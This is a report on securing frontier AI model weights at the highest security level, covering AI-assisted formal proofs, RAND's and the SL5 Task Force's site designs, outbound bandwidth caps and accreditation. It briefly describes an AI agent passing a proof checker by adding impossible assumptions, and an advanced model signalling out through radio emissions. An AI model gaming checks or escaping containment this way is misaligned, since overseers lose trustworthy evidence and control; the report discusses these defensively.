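Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that AI is well suited to writing proofs because, although a language model may write nonsense, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The user therefore does not have to trust the model or even understand the proof. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, describes an extreme case. He knew little about financial mathematics, but in three weeks Anthropic's AI model Claude gave him a finished proof, more than 100,000 lines long, of a recent result in that field.

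*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. They started from existing tests that feed a program random input to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude then proved the compiled code would exit normally, without a memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes.

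The proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed. But most of these proofs establish a weaker property than seL4's, and a library could satisfy it by exiting normally even after copying a secret into the wrong file.

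The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a comparatively simple processor design, while most servers use x86 or ARM. In October 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 published a proof about a complete x86 program, about six weeks after starting the project. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder x86 code is to verify. A standard function that compares two pieces of text took 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version, which the library's programmers had optimised for speed.

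*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is one specialist's account of verifying a system from its software down to its circuits. It concludes that machine checking is now essential to productivity with AI because it makes AI's output usable. The author cautions that a specialist's experience may not apply to others.

If AI cut the labour by 99%, the 16,000 person-years needed to write proofs for 10 million lines of drivers and firmware would fall to 160, which a large chip maker could afford. The cost of writing proofs may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle.

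### Specifications, hardware and timing

Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* takes its title from this problem. Before proving a GPU's resource manager correct, engineers would have to decide what every type of command should do, including when two arrive together or memory runs out. Fermat's Last Theorem, by comparison, fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it states.

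AI can draft specifications, but the checker cannot catch a draft that describes the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples. Researchers asked Claude to model a particular program that keeps copies of data consistent across servers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every formal check but had little to do with the program. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code. In another study, the checker accepted 89.5% of the mathematical statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, though the figures come from other researchers.

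A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI system that was given a false arithmetic step starting from 3<sup>x</sup> = 5 and declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so any conclusion could be proved from it, including the false step. Similarly, an agent told to repair a proof after a driver update could add an assumption that the driver never meets in practice. The checker would accept the repaired proof, and the site would lose its protection without warning.

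A proof about software also needs a mathematical model of the hardware. Leip's model describes ordinary programs on x86 Linux, and the published proof assumes a specific processor and no outside interference with the program. In a GPU cluster, GPUs and network cards constantly violate the second assumption by reading and writing memory on their own. Outsiders would also struggle to model the GPU, because NVIDIA has not documented the registers that remain accessible in the H100's protected mode.

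Most formal models leave out timing, power use and radio emissions. The Infineon library behind EUCLEAK produced correct signatures, so a proof that covered only its results would not have revealed the flaw. Verifiers can also require that a program's sequence of steps not depend on a secret, which would probably have exposed it. They cannot prove from the code that the chip draws the same power whatever the secret is, so a laboratory still has to measure the power use.

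### Candidates in a GPU cluster

According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a June 2026 RAND paper examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published the following month, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that proofs will secure substantial parts of the infrastructure but will not remove every risk.

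The prospects vary greatly between layers.

| Layer | Prospect of a useful proof | What a certifier would still check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and boot loader | Good, because the main rule is to run only signed code | Custody of the signing key, and resistance to voltage and laser faults |
| Key-handling block | Good, if the vendor separates it from other functions | Leaks through timing, power use and emissions |
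| Cryptographic libraries and network encryption | Good, because public standards supply much of the specification | Timing leaks and the source of random numbers |
| Isolation layer on the main processor | Good, as AWS has shown on its own hardware | Hardware assumptions, and commands that the proof leaves out |
| Software that serves the model, and programs that run on the GPU | Uncertain, with research under way | Whether the specification covers every way that users share a GPU |
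| GPU resource manager and driver | Partial, beginning with memory errors | Intended behaviour of each command, and undocumented hardware |
| Network-card firmware, management controllers and scheduler | Partial, for selected functions | Most privileges, settings and interactions |

Work on several of these layers has begun. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company is proving, with help from AI agents, that new cryptographic code in its SymCrypt library follows published standards. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a British-funded project that aims to build verified software for serving language models. One of the project's concerns is that a flaw could expose one customer's queries to another on the same GPU. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* points to a start-up that is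 describing PTX, NVIDIA's published language for GPU programs, in Lean. Proofs at that level would still depend on NVIDIA's closed software, which translates PTX into the GPU's own instructions.

The resource manager is harder to verify, but doing so may become feasible. NVIDIA's main management processor uses the RISC-V design, so the tools that Anthropic and Theorem developed might apply to its firmware. A proof that the firmware has no memory errors would rule out a large class of flaws that attackers exploit, but it would not show that the firmware rejects every command that could expose the weights.

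For any layer with a proof, a certifier could spend much less time on each update. Suppose NVIDIA supplied a proof about the compiled file with every release of its boot loader. The certifier's computer would run the checker, confirm that the proof contains no unproved steps, and record the file's fingerprint. As with S.A.F.E.'s short reports, the site could then compare the fingerprint with each GPU's attestation. If the specification, assumptions and hardware model were unchanged since the last release, nobody would need to read the proof. If NVIDIA had changed any of them, a person would have to study the changes, even if an AI system had written the new proof in an afternoon.

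This check would also help if someone stole NVIDIA's signing key. The loader would accept malicious firmware signed with that key, but the site could refuse to release weights to any GPU whose firmware fingerprint did not match firmware with a checked proof.

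## Two proposed designs for SL5 sites

Machine-checked proofs can reduce the work of re-examining a component after each update. Two designs published in 2026 would also leave fewer components to examine, because most of the site's software would be unable to send the weights out even if an attacker controlled it. RAND's design is for a data centre that only runs finished models, while the SL5 Task Force's draft standard also covers training and research.

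### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site purpose-built for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions. Strict partitions divide the site into realms. Data diodes and formally verified protocols control what crosses between realms. The site runs fixed software, has limited connectivity and restricts physical access.

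A protocol here is a set of rules for exchanging messages. A proof might show that the realm holding the weights can send out only answers of up to a certain length.

RAND's method is called "concept-to-circuit" because engineers start from the site's purpose and work down to its hardware. They include only the features that the purpose requires and use formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe the early steps of what is probably the same project. They adapted STPA, a safety engineering technique that begins with the losses a system must prevent. Their team drew a generic version of the data centre's work, cut unnecessary steps and features aggressively, and defined how each remaining controller had to behave. It then repeated the process in more detail.

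If users can wait for a technician to restart a failed server by hand, such a team could leave out the management controllers that let staff restart servers remotely. Nobody would then have to examine or patch the controllers' firmware. Comer and Young made several choices of this kind. Their data centre offers an intermittent service that tolerates delays, uses custom equipment, restricts physical deliveries and keeps few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside".

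Fixed software suits slow certification because a two-year evaluation is much less of a problem if the site will run the evaluated version for years afterwards. New software would probably enter as a complete release, which reviewers would examine before anyone installed it. But a flaw discovered after the release would stay in place until the next one, and an attacker might exploit it by submitting a malicious question. The diodes could still hinder theft of the weights, but the attacker might read other users' questions or alter the answers they receive.

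### Whether builders could start today

According to RAND, organisations can build these sites today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, RAND had judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. Both can be true because a site with one narrow job is much easier to secure than a whole AI company.

The claim is most convincing at the boundaries between realms. Fox's data diode has an EAL7 certificate, and seL4 and Amazon's isolation engine show that engineers can verify a small component that separates programs. The evidence is weaker for the equipment inside the realms. The H100's validation covers its cryptography but not the large body of firmware that handles the weights, and any custom device would need its own design and evaluation. Adam estimated that a new cross-domain device would take at least two to five years.

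RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so "today" seems to mean that builders could begin without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, not that a customer could order a certified site.

The report recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, but not for general use, because their connectivity is limited, their software is fixed and access is restricted. Many of the customers would be government bodies, which already have officials who can authorize a system to operate. These officials could rely on existing certificates for the diodes, but they would need specialists to judge whether the protocol specifications and the custom hardware were adequate.

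### The Task Force's weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard has to accommodate people who change software all day. The Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* describes a private network that a company would build with no connection to outside networks. The network could extend to other data centres and an office in San Francisco, as long as every location met the same physical rules.

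Inside this network, weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, such as training systems. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Researchers mostly work outside the enclaves and send requests to the models through controlled connections.

An enclave runs only programs on the company's approved list. Code must first pass testing and receive a digital signature, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A new accelerator driver would therefore need the company's approval before it entered an enclave, and the accelerators would also reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. In the wider network, researchers and AI models can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments with few privileges. The draft requires testing suited to a state attacker, but it does not specify an outside certificate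 to show that the testing was good enough.

It is more specific about encryption between facilities. Each link needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, and NIST must have validated their cryptographic modules to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include whether Level 3 is sufficient or the threat requires NSA Type 1 devices.

The accelerator requirements are the hardest to meet because manufacturers must design the features into the chip. Each accelerator needs a built-in identity, protected key storage, encrypted links to other accelerators and resistance to physical tampering. It must also be able to block the server from accessing accelerator memory without relying on the server's main processor. Current Blackwell accelerators cannot do this.

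Another requirement is that permitted operations must not leak weights when combined. One approved operation might copy some weights into the area for results, and another might send that area to the server. Each is routine, but together they export the weights. The SL5 Task Force sees promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. Companies could instead combine many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in sequence. That would not require the chip maker's help, but it could complicate their own software.

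Such hardware takes years to develop, so companies have to negotiate with chip makers while the design can still change. The Task Force does not know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for its 2028 or 2029 target. When they arrive, the company would test a sample to check that the accelerators isolate memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. Those tests would confirm that the features work in ordinary conditions, but not that they withstand a skilled attack.

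The latest revision of the SL5 standard, dated 4 June 2026, is still labelled version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). Under the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, the company's own security chief or site security manager still approves the facility. The company therefore doesn't have to find a government sponsor, but the person who approves the site may be under pressure to open it on time and may not know the attack methods that intelligence agencies keep secret. The SL5 Task Force lists as unresolved whether private self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

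### How a narrow exit shrinks the trusted computing base

RAND's partitions and the Task Force's enclaves rely on the same principle. If software can read the weights but has no fast way to send them out, a flaw in that software matters much less. The draft standard uses hardware to limit how many bits per second can leave an enclave.

Suppose a company runs a two-terabyte model on 1,250 servers and wants to claim that nobody can send a useful copy of the weights out over the network in less than a year. In an ordinary cluster, that claim depends on almost every component, because an intruder who compromises any network card or driver might find a route to the internet.

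The company then rebuilds the site with two connections. Software and questions enter through a fast data diode, and answers leave through a link that cannot carry more than 100 kilobits per second. Sending two terabytes through that link would take about five years.

| Component | Must it be trusted in the ordinary cluster? | Must it be trusted behind the diode and the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware, drivers and CUDA libraries | Yes | No |
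| Main processors and operating systems | Yes | No |
| Network cards, switches and management controllers | Yes | No |
| Scheduler, containers and the software that serves the model | Yes | No |
| Firewall | Yes | The diode and the cap replace it |
| Inbound diode | Not present | Yes |
| Device that enforces the outbound cap | Not present | Yes |
| Walls, cabling and shielding, which prevent other exits | Yes | Yes |
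| Staff who can reach the equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Keys that encrypt stored copies of the weights | Yes | Yes |

The components that this claim does not depend on contain most of the code and receive most of the updates. The company could install a new driver without weakening the evidence for the claim, because that evidence already allows for a malicious driver. The devices that remain at the boundary have simple functions and could stay the same for years. A cap built as a fixed-clock circuit with no software might suit an EAL7 evaluation about as well as a diode does.

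The diode and the cap depend on each other. Fox's certificate assumes that every connection between the two networks is a diode pointing the same way, and a site that returns answers breaks that assumption. The diode would still stop data from leaving over the fast inbound connection, but limiting theft would then depend on the cap.

Unlike a filter, a cap on the speed of outgoing data works even if the model's answers hide stolen data. The company can assume that every outgoing bit is stolen and set the cap low enough that the theft would take too long.

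| Outbound cap | Time to send two terabytes | Plain text the site could send per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 18 million words |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 180 million words |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months | 1.8 billion words |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 18 billion words |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.8 trillion words |

At 100 kilobits per second, 10,000 analysts could each receive 18,000 words a day, but a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would need a much faster link. A thief could shrink the weights by rounding them. If a copy a quarter of the size were still useful, sending it would take 15 months instead of five years. The company should therefore calculate the cap from the smallest copy worth stealing.

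The cap does not slow work inside an enclave. According to VentureBeat, the GPUs in one rack of NVIDIA's Rubin generation can exchange 260 terabytes per second, so moving two terabytes between them would take about eight milliseconds.

### Secrets, sabotage and people

The bandwidth cap does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would pass through a 100-kilobit-per-second link in under three milliseconds. The draft standard requires companies to use encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed the cap. If an intruder leaked the key for a disk holding the weights and an accomplice stole the disk, they would have the weights without sending them over the network. The software that handles those keys therefore has to stay in the trusted computing base.

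Ideas for better training methods are also small. In *Security*, a talk on data centres, Thiergart (2025) calls them much harder to secure than weights, since a valuable secret can be a couple of lines of code. RAND has published a separate framework for protecting such ideas that lists 44 ways of attacking them.

A malicious driver could damage a training run by altering a few calculations, without sending any data outside. Thiergart warns that covert sabotage could gradually reduce a model's performance and waste resources before anyone noticed. To claim that its models were unaltered, a company would again have to examine most of the components that the cap had excluded, including the accelerators, the scheduler and every other component that could change the weights.

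Attackers could also get in through training data. The draft standard requires companies to isolate outside data, screen it automatically and have people review what the screening flags. But the SL5 Task Force concedes that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and it does not know whether research will solve the problem.

Insiders can bypass the link, because two terabytes fit on one small drive. The draft standard requires at least two vetted people to be present in the protected areas and two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. Private companies cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as governments can, so the Task Force leaves open whether governments would have to help. RAND's design reduces insider risk by needing fewer people on site.

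Someone who reached a running accelerator could also try to read the weights directly from the chip. *AI Security Priorities* describes a proposed "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant device. It would have no general-purpose software and accept only a few commands. An examiner could then concentrate on the module, but a manufacturer would first have to build one that ran large models at a useful speed.

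The boundary devices become more attractive targets once the whole site depends on them. A spy could alter the cap before delivery, or persuade a technician to connect a second cable around it. Two caps of different designs in series would help against a faulty or altered device, but not against the extra cable. Malicious software, or an advanced model, could also avoid the cables by varying a machine's radio emissions to send signals, so the draft standard requires shielded racks for systems that process the most sensitive models. The shielding must reduce the power of those emissions by a factor of 10 billion.

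### The cost to research

Researchers could object that these restrictions would slow the work that makes a frontier laboratory valuable. They often write a short program, look at the result and revise the program. If testing and signing each version took one day, a researcher who now tries ten versions in an afternoon would need two working weeks to try them one after another inside an enclave. A competitor without such rules could pull ahead. Thiergart accepts much of this argument. She says the strict separation of information typical of government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre.

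RAND limits its design to customers who can work within its restrictions. The Task Force tries to keep most research outside the enclaves, where staff can run unreviewed code and work from ordinary cities. Companies can use less outbound bandwidth by moving data-heavy systems into an enclave, or by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its answer. A powerful model inside an enclave could also plan an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out.

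These measures would help people who mainly need a model's answers. They would do less for researchers who study or modify the weights, since all their code would have to pass through the approval process.

Training across several sites could be even harder. Enclaves cannot connect directly to each other, and the SL5 Task Force acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible. One idea, which it calls speculative, is to carry updates between sites on physical media once a day. If the sites would normally exchange updates every ten seconds, one delivery would replace 8,640 exchanges.

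The Task Force also wants laboratories to be able to prepare SL5 in advance and activate it when the threat justifies it. Thiergart and colleagues aim for activation within six months of the decision to activate. This would postpone much of the loss of productivity, but a state could copy the weights during those six months or before the decision. Leading laboratories are also far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies were at or just below SL3 in December 2026.

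Neither proposal includes measurements of how much it would slow research. The Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, a research training programme. Those sites could provide the measurements if similar teams attempted the same research tasks with and without the restrictions and the laboratories published how long each team took.

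## An assurance process for an SL5 site: who decides, on what evidence and how often

Someone has to decide that an SL5 site as a whole is safe enough before it holds model weights, and decide again as its software changes. US agencies already make similar decisions when they authorize a system to operate.

### How an official accepts a system's risk

US law makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of its systems. In practice, a senior manager called the authorizing official decides whether each system may run. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of military approvals, describes the steps. The team that owns the system rates how sensitive its information is and selects security controls from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000, of which military systems typically need several hundred. The team puts the controls in place, assessors check them, and the official decides whether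 to accept the remaining risk. Contractors can assess the controls, but only a government official can accept the risk.

Each authorization applies to one use, so a different unit that wants the same software for another purpose needs a separate authorization. Likewise, approval to run a finished model for government analysts would not cover training a new model on the same machines.

Authorizations last up to three years. An official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems, so familiar-looking paperwork can influence the decision more than a system's actual security does. Carroll found no reliable figures on how long approval takes, but it took up to 36 months in one company's survey of 20 projects.

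Officials also have little reason to hurry, because they may take the blame for a breach but not for a delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software problems had caused civilian deaths while critical fixes waited for approval. At an AI site, the same caution could leave a known GPU flaw unfixed for months.

### Continuous authorization and its results so far

In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, got approval for its development process instead of for each version of its software. Its developers could then release updates that passed agreed checks without seeking approval again. Continuous authorizations like this one do not make the first authorization any easier to get. A 2022 Pentagon memo, quoted by FedTech (2025), calls them "a privilege". To qualify under criteria from 2024, a team must monitor its security controls continuously, actively defend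 the system and build security checks into development.

In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a broader reform intended to replace "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous ones. Its chief information officer has said the overhaul is under way (GovCIO, *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*), but Carroll considers it too new to assess.

Civilian agencies have more results to show. FedRAMP, a program of the General Services Administration (GSA), assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. GSA (2025) reported that authorization times had fallen from an average of more than a year to about five weeks. FedRAMP's newest route, 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated tests of the service.

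FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions in its pilot of 20x for moderately sensitive data (FedRAMP, 2026). It approved the first services 108 days after the pilot began and six more providers in the following seven weeks. It finalized the rules in June (Bennet, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, 2026). In November the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at roughly the pilot's level (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, 2026).

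These results are evidence that the process is fast, but not that it ensures security. Assessors in the pilot were unsure how deeply to test, and submissions to an earlier pilot ranged from "extremely high quality" to "terribly confusing", according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The program also covers only unclassified services, so it has not been tested against an SL5-level attacker.

Automation still requires staff. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that FedRAMP's budget had halved to $11 million and that it had 28 employees after losing about 50. Agencies have also struggled to monitor systems after approving them. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but in June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still urging three agencies to implement it fully, according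 to *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026).

An SL5 site could borrow the idea of approving a process for making changes, but it would have to treat automated evidence more carefully, because an intruder who controls a server can make its monitoring software report that nothing is wrong. The most important evidence should therefore come from devices the intruder cannot easily reach, such as the one that limits outgoing data.

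### Standards and proposals for AI sites

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. It recommends that NIST write one in phases, ending with protection against state attackers.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well for their intended uses but do not fit AI training. For example, they rely on a site inspecting traffic as it passes certain points, but the networks between accelerators have no such points. They also give too little protection to checkpoints. These are copies of the model that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a crash, so stealing one amounts to stealing the model.

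FAI recommends starting with NIST's strictest general set of controls and adding rules for AI equipment. It would give the highest protection to the network that manages servers and firmware, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster. An authorizing official would then have a better checklist, but would still need evidence that each control withstands a state attacker.

NIST has begun work on guidelines. The July 2026 draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides a site into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It ranks firmware tampering among the most significant threats, because malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system. It recommends planning tests and monitoring from the earliest stages of site design. The draft contains no certification scheme and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to separate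 work. According to the draft, hardware in large AI sites fails daily, sometimes hourly, so any approval process would have to cover a steady flow of replacement parts.

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records, payment cards and other fields, and found that organisations often fall short when nobody independent checks them. The Pentagon once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. *GAO Says DOD Should Better Assess Contractors' Cyber Risk* (Setty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the GAO said the Pentagon was still not checking its contractors enough. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief accredit an SL5 site, and this record is a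 strong argument against that.

Mitch and colleagues had too little data on actual security to tell which kind of regime works best. They outline several possible regimes for AI. The strictest would be mandatory, under the Department of Commerce, but even its toughest requirements are meant for roughly SL3 and SL4.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program, led by the White House, to make SL5 possible within two to three years. Government departments would fund better hardware protection, set up laboratories for attacking AI equipment and build small sites that run finished models. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The small sites would also be a good place to test an accreditation process before a company depended on it.

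Congress has so far concentrated on the speed of government approvals. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for 2026 sets deadlines for military authorizations and requires written reasons for delays. As Carroll describes it, the section does not require or fund the certification of private AI sites. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three major proposals before Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. For now, a company would probably accept outside accreditation only by choice or as a condition of a government contract.

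### Sorting components by how often they change

None of these proposals includes a procedure for deciding when a new GPU driver may run beside the weights. A site could build one by examining each component as deeply as its rate of change allows and relying on containment for whatever the examiners miss.

| Components | Evidence required | Reviewer | Time limit | What still protects the weights if the component is flawed |
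|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon and boundary devices, which change every few years | Evaluation at EAL6 or EAL7 where the device is simple enough, and physical attacks on samples | An assigned laboratory and a government attack team | 24 months, before installation | A second device of a different design, and staff who can disconnect the link |
| Boot firmware and isolation code, which change a few times a year | A machine-checked proof about the compiled file | The accrediting body's proof checker, and specialists if the specification or assumptions change | 1 day, or 30 days if specialists are needed | The cap on outgoing data |
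| Drivers and runtimes, which change every few weeks | Source-code changes, a repeatable build, and tests on a spare server | Evaluators based at the site | 10 working days, or 3 for an urgent fix | The cap on outgoing data |
| Research code, which changes many times a day | Automated tests and a second engineer's signature | Company staff, with evaluators checking a sample | 1 hour | Few privileges, and the cap if the code runs inside an enclave |

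Most of the kinds of evidence come from existing practice. Common Criteria laboratories evaluate simple devices, proof checkers can recheck boot code, and S.A.F.E. reviewers already read the changes between firmware versions. The draft SL5 standard supplies the cap and the confinement of research code. The grouping, the choice of reviewers and the time limits are inferences, and the combination is untested.

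A government official would first inspect the whole site, including its cabling, guards and staff, and decide whether to accept the risk. The authorization would list the changes the site may make without further approval, which could include installing a new device driver. The list could not include a faster outbound link or an extra cable, because either would weaken the containment on which the other approvals depend.

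Other checks would recur whether or not the software had changed.

| How often | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each time a GPU requests weights | A key server compares the GPU's attestation with a list of approved versions | Attestation exists, but the approved list is inferred |
| Daily | Evaluators read the count of outgoing bits from the boundary device | Inferred |
| Quarterly | Government teams attack the site | Nevo's proposal |
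| Every six months | Evaluators review the drivers and firmware in full, not just the latest changes | Inferred |
| Yearly | The official renews or refuses the authorization | Existing practice for cross-domain devices |

The six-month review interval follows from the bandwidth cap. Through a link limited to 100 kilobits per second, an intruder could send out 197 gigabytes in six months. If a two-terabyte model were still useful at a quarter of its size, that would be 39% of a usable copy, rising to 79% after a year. The cap gives reviewers time to find a malicious driver before a full usable copy gets out, but only if they carry out the reviews in that time.

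Because the cap does not protect small secrets, the keys that encrypt stored weights should stay in the key server, which needs the same scrutiny as a boundary device.

The process would need at least two review teams. If five suppliers together sent the site about 33 updates a year and each review took two weeks, two teams would have 19 two-week slots a year left for the six-monthly reviews and unexpected work.

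### An urgent driver fix on a Monday

Suppose a GPU maker announces on a Monday morning that its driver sometimes fails to clear GPU memory between jobs, so one user's program can read data another user left behind. Guo and Tomlinson describe this kind of weakness. The maker supplies a new driver that comes with new GPU firmware. The site has 1,250 servers, holds a two-terabyte model and caps outbound traffic at 100 kilobits per second.

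The site's security officer first stops different users' jobs from sharing a GPU. This removes most of the danger while the evaluators examine the fix.

| Day | Check | Who signs | Where the new driver may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The maker's signature is valid, and evaluators who build the driver from source get an identical file | The evaluators | A test server without weights |
| Tuesday | Two evaluators read every change | Both evaluators | The test server |
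| Wednesday | The fix stops the known attack, and standard calculations give the right answers | The lead evaluator, then the security officer | The test server |
| Thursday | Attestations from 12 servers match the approved versions | The key server checks automatically | 12 servers, beside the weights |
| Friday | The 12 servers have run for a day without crashes or wrong results | The security officer and a second manager | Half the servers |
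| Next Monday | The wider trial has caused no problems | The security officer and a second manager | All servers |

Monday's build could reveal malicious code that an attacker inserted through the maker's build system. This check works only if the same source code always produces the same file. If the maker's tools cannot do that, evaluators would have to watch the maker build the driver.

The time needed on Tuesday depends on the size of the fix. An evaluator who could check 200 lines an hour would need ten hours to read a 2,000-line fix carefully once, but 500 hours for a release that also added new features and changed 100,000 lines. The site's contract should therefore require the maker to issue urgent fixes separately from new features.

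On Wednesday the test server uses random numbers in place of the weights. Comparing its results with the old driver's would reveal ordinary mistakes, but could easily miss sabotage that starts only under rare conditions.

The GPU server must supply two attestations on Thursday. The GPU's signed report covers its firmware and settings, but much of the driver runs on the server's main processor, which must supply its own report. The key server releases the key to the weights only if both reports match the approved list. A match confirms only that the GPU server is running the versions the evaluators approved.

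Once every server has the fix, the security officer removes the old driver from the approved list. An intruder who reinstalled it to bring back the flaw would then get no weights.

The government official does not sign anything that week, because the authorization already covers changes of this kind. The official receives the records and can stop the rollout at any point.

If attackers were already exploiting the flaw and separating users' jobs did not stop them, the officer might install the fix on Monday night, before the review. Even if the new driver were malicious, it could send out no more than 7.6 gigabytes, about 0.4% of the model, by the following Monday. With that limit in place, an unreviewed fix would usually be a smaller risk than a flaw attackers were already exploiting. The evaluators would still finish their review by Wednesday, and if the fix failed it, the company would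 discard any training done on the new driver.

### Independent reviewers with the power to refuse

This timetable depends on evaluators being able to read the maker's source code. FAI notes that buyers have little leverage because few companies make AI hardware. Several AI companies acting together would have more leverage, and so would a government that made source access a condition of its purchases. If the maker would not let the code leave its offices, evaluators could read it there.

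Some evaluators would also need security clearances, since agencies keep many of the attack methods states use secret. Nevo proposes faster clearances for key people in the industry. Suitable evaluators are scarce because, according to Carroll, few people are skilled at attacking systems and also know the approval process.

Under the Common Criteria and S.A.F.E., the vendor chooses and pays its examiner, who may be lenient to keep the vendor's business. The body that accredits SL5 sites could instead collect fees from vendors and site owners and assign laboratories in rotation. Carroll describes a similar problem in government, where some projects shop around for the authorizing official who seems least demanding, so a site should not choose its official either.

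The accrediting body would also have to test its reviewers. Mitch and colleagues cite a study of the scanning services that check companies handling payment cards. Some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious unresolved weaknesses received certificates. The accrediting body could plant harmless flaws in a few updates to measure how often its reviewers catch them.

No commercial tester can fully imitate a state. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins, deception and real employees' login details. The NSA already offers free testing to defence contractors. Surviving these attacks would be good evidence that a site is secure, though far from proof. If each exercise had a one-in-four chance of finding an existing way in, four exercises would still miss it 32% of the time.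 The records of what the teams found would also be valuable to a spy, a danger Carroll raises about any large collection of vulnerability data.

AI companies have set a precedent for evaluators who work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors the following month. At an SL5 site, resident evaluators could start reviewing an urgent fix within minutes. They would need the power to block it, and they would have to rotate regularly so that they did not grow too close to the people they were checking.

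Approval means little unless someone can withdraw it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a power plant's licence, and FedRAMP can revoke a cloud service's authorization. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators use such powers sparingly and usually ask for a repair plan first. Their proposal for AI companies would allow, for example, 30 days to fix a critical failure. That is far too long if the failure is an unguarded gigabit cable, because an attacker could use it to copy out a whole model within hours. The official also needs measures short of withdrawal that take effect at once, such as cutting the outbound link or stopping the key server from releasing keys.

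### Government accreditation or an industry body

A government accreditor could use secret knowledge of attacks, vet staff and test the site with its own attack teams. It would not depend on AI companies for income, and Congress could give it the power to close a site. Mitch and colleagues expect a mandatory government regime to provide the most security of the options they compare, and to cost companies the most.

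Its main weaknesses would be slowness and unstable support. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities, and its legal authority to enforce those rules expired in 2023. FedRAMP's staff was cut just as it was trying to approve more services. An accreditor with similar problems could not review a driver in three days.

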